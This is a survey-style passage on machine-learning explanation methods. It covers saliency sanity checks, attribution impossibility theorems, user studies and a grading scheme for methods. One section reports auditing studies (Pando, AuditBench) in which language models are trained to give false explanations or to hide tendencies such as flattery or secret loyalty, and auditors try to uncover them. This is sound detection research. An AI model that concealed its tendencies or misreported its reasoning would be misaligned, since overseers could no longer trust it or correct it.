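Explanation methods answer different questions, but this doesn't explain all the disagreement between them, and practitioners had no good way to resolve it. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose that method 66.7% of the time. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

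*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the amount of disagreement adjustable by developers. This would help a bank avoid sending contradictory letters. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a test of faithfulness is still necessary.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that judging heatmaps by whether they looked sensible, as researchers often did at the time, could be badly misleading. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back. If a method explains what a network has learned, its heatmap should change greatly once the learned weights are gone.

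Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM heatmaps by guided backpropagation heatmaps, also failed. The heatmaps from both failed methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

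For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers displayed the scores with their signs. When they did, the ranking of the pixels bore no resemblance to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so parts of the image stay visible in the scores.

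In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training images' labels and trained networks to memorise them. The explanations from gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation fall into the same category on every dimension that most taxonomies use. Both are post-hoc and local, need access to a network's internals, and produce attributions that people view as heatmaps. Yet plain gradients are sensitive to the model, while guided backpropagation almost isn't. The two methods also differ in design, because only guided backpropagation modifies gradients during the backward pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight local methods and found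 that all those that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomizing the model's weights. A reader could therefore have predicted guided backpropagation's failure from its procedure, but not from the usual categories.

Passing these tests is a low bar. It shows that an explanation depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

### What complete attributions can't reveal

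Sometimes a whole category shares a weakness that can be proved mathematically. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties known from their design. A method is complete, in the sense used for integrated gradients, if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many people consider this a reason to trust them.

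Suppose that two banks' models depend only on the debt ratio, and that the baseline is an applicant with a ratio of 25%:

| Debt ratio | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (baseline) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.735 |
| 42% | 0.686 | 0.725 |
| 45% (our applicant) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Model B's score falls steadily as the debt ratio increases, while model A's falls until the ratio reaches 40% and then rises. Every complete and linear method gives the applicant's debt ratio the same attribution in both models, 0.71 − 0.81 = −0.10. But cutting the ratio from 45% to 42% would raise the applicant's score at bank B and lower it at bank A, so no rule for turning −0.10 into advice can be right at both banks. A plain gradient would distinguish the models, because the slope at 45% is positive for A and negative for B.

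The theorem generalises this example. Let p be the chance that an analyst who sees only the attribution gives the right answer when the model's output rises with the feature, and q the same chance when it falls, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

p + q ≤ 1

An analyst who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets p = q = 0.5, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The proof requires models flexible enough to bend away from the applicant, as model A does, and ordinary neural networks meet this requirement. The proof doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

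The same argument applies to whether a feature matters at all, since a model can be highly sensitive to a feature whose Shapley value is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results, but those values don't support that conclusion.

Attributions may work much better on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to judge which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

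These results are about particular questions. SHAP still divides the difference from the baseline exactly as its axioms require, so anyone who wants that division can use it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features together.

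A later theorem covers more methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The cause is the same Rashomon effect that Rudin uses to argue for simple models. Suppose a bank records both the debt ratio and the total debt, and retrains its model every quarter. One quarter's model may rely mostly on the ratio and the next on the total, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model, so it couldn't be stable. The bank can avoid this conflict by ranking the two features as tied, but then the ranking is not complete, because it no longer orders every pair.

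### Tests on models with planted behaviour

People often assume that access to a language model's internals helps an auditor find things that conversations with the model don't reveal. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and measure how much each tool helps an auditor find it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a secret decision tree that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false rule, and some learned no explanations. An investigator, also a language model, saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

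When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used their internals. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients reflect which facts caused the decision, whereas the other tools mostly detect which facts are in the text.

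The paper also proves that any such tool can improve accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision beyond what the investigator already knows. Even a tool that reads every neuron therefore cannot improve accuracy if it only repeats what the investigator has already learned from the model's answers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used larger models and behaviours closer to what safety researchers worry about. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to reveal it when asked. An investigator agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden tendency.

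With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the target model then continued. Without the second model, the same technique left the success rate near 35.5%. Both versions belong to the same category, so the difference came from how well the software helped the agent use the technique.

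Tools that used internals did less well, and their results varied widely within the category. Two of them used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it answers. Steering beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours when the researchers derived the direction from prompts that draw out confessions, but success fell to 22.3% when they derived it from honest and dishonest answers. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

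The two benchmarks' results for sparse autoencoders agree, at least for this purpose. But both used dictionaries that other researchers had trained before anyone planted the behaviours, so the dictionaries may have lacked entries for them. Neither tested whether sparse autoencoders help people discover concepts nobody thought to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools can find good evidence that the agent ignores, loses among irrelevant results or fails to turn into a hypothesis, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

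The usefulness of tools that used internals also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker kind of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that all three of its internal tools helped an auditor find a planted racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding a bias about age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether any of these gains carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

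### Evidence from people

Most explanations are meant for people, but controlled comparisons of how well different categories of method help them are still rare in machine learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, about five times the share that included a user study.

Existing experiments give little support to simple rules about categories. Krishna and colleagues cite two studies of how people use interpretability methods. In one, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. An ante-hoc explanation matches the model by construction, but this doesn't make the reader better at judging the model. In the other, by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists misunderstood common interpretability tools and couldn't use them effectively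 to debug models. The legal experts who judged explanations of a refused loan were divided about SHAP and LORE, even though both methods were suitable in theory.

### Grading methods one by one

If a category can't guarantee usefulness, an alternative is to grade each method on its record. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed such a scheme, called TRUST. It has five tiers, each of which requires stronger evidence from outside the method itself:

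1. The model predicts well, the explanation describes it accurately, and the information is relevant to a particular person's task.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which are real and which are decoys.
3. Similar inputs get similar explanations, and people from different professions understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of datasets and tasks, including some where the right answer is known.
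5. Somebody acts on an explanation, for example by running a new experiment, and the result confirms it.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) find combinations of features that repeatedly occur together in decision trees. CD-T finds circuits in transformers, and SPEX finds interactions between words by masking parts of a text. Generative causal testing (GCT) proposes what a brain region responds to, then tests the idea by playing people stories written to activate that region.

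| What the tier asks for | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy and relevance | robust | partial | partial | partial |
| 2. Checks by experts | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 3. Stability and shared meaning | robust | partial | unaddressed | partial |
| 4. Transfer to other data and tasks | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 5. Confirmation by acting on it | robust | unaddressed | unaddressed | robust |

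A taxonomy classifies a method by what its design permits, but TRUST bases its grades on evidence that someone has done it. SPEX, for example, is model-agnostic, so in principle it transfers to any language model, but it gets only a "partial" for transfer because its inventors have tried it on only a handful of datasets.

The strongest evidence for iRF comes from a study of heart disease, in which laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations that the method suggested. Sanchez and Yu also count a study of fruit flies under the fifth tier because earlier experiments supported 80% of the 20 interactions that iRF ranked highest. But the tier requires a new test, and those experiments were already in the literature.

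The grades need independent confirmation. Yu co-authored the work behind all four methods, and the development of iRF inspired the scheme, so iRF's top grade isn't surprising. Sanchez and Yu give no rule for separating "partial" from "robust", and nobody has shown that other graders would reach the same results. The scheme also fits science better than banking, although Sanchez and Yu want people to use it for contesting decisions too. A fifth-tier test of counterfactual explanations for loans might measure how many refused applicants got a loan after taking the advice and reapplying.

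### What a category can exclude

A method's category is more reliable for ruling the method out than for recommending it. The procedure alone can be enough to rule a method out, but whether to recommend it also depends on the model, the settings and the person using it.

| Known from the design | Use that it excludes | Use that it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and linear attribution | inferring from the score alone whether raising a feature would raise a flexible model's output | showing which features account for the difference from a baseline |
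| Gradient at one input | reliable advice about large changes | advice about very small changes |
| Surrogate model | proof that the original model uses a feature | a readable summary of its behaviour |
| Counterfactual explanation | a full list of what counted against someone | advice on what to change |
| Needs the model's internals | use by someone who can only submit queries | finding behaviour that the model conceals |
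| Ante-hoc explanation | explaining a different model that is already in use | helping people notice the model's errors |

When an explanation isn't enough to support a use on its own, a further check can sometimes fill the gap. For example, our applicant's debt ratio had a SHAP score of −0.10, which doesn't establish that paying off debts would help. The bank can run the model once with the lower debt ratio before it puts that advice in a letter.
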